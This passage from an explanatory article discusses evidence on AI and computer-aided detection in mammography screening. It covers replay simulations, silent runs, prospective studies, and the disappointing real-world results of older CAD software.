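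In the Aberdeen study, a coding error also stopped the images of 4,992 women (29%) from reaching the AI, a problem that a replay would never reveal.

Google's mammography AI shows how the first step of a replay can fail on new patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 British mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with the AI, and forecast a 17.7% increase in detection. Researchers then ran the AI silently at 12 sites and found that the new data differed enough from the old to require new thresholds. The silent run couldn't test the detection forecast.

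*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a prospective study in Korea, where screening normally uses one reader. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. This is some evidence that AI support also helps in programmes without double reading.

### The earlier experience with computer-aided detection

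Computer-aided detection (CAD) is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. It did well in reader studies and became common in American clinics in the 2000s, but its results there were disappointing. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

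Critics objected that few facilities in the study used CAD and that their radiologists were still learning how to respond to CAD's many false marks. A larger study by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 partly answered these objections. It covered more than 600,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, when CAD was no longer new. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it found a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

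Neither study was randomised, so differences between patients or clinics might hide a small benefit. But CAD is unlikely to have helped as much as the reader studies had suggested. One possible reason is that radiologists paid less attention to areas without a mark, as Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues had found in an experiment with cancers that the software failed to mark.

CAD's failure is a reason to distrust forecasts from reader studies, but it is not strong evidence against current AI systems, which are more accurate. With CAD's problems in mind, Leibig and colleagues called for careful training and monitoring of radiologists who use their system. The system's safety net also stays hidden until a radiologist has judged the mammogram, so a missing mark can't influence that first judgment. Radiologists in MASAI did see the AI's marks, and their specificity was 98.5%, the same as with standard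 double reading.
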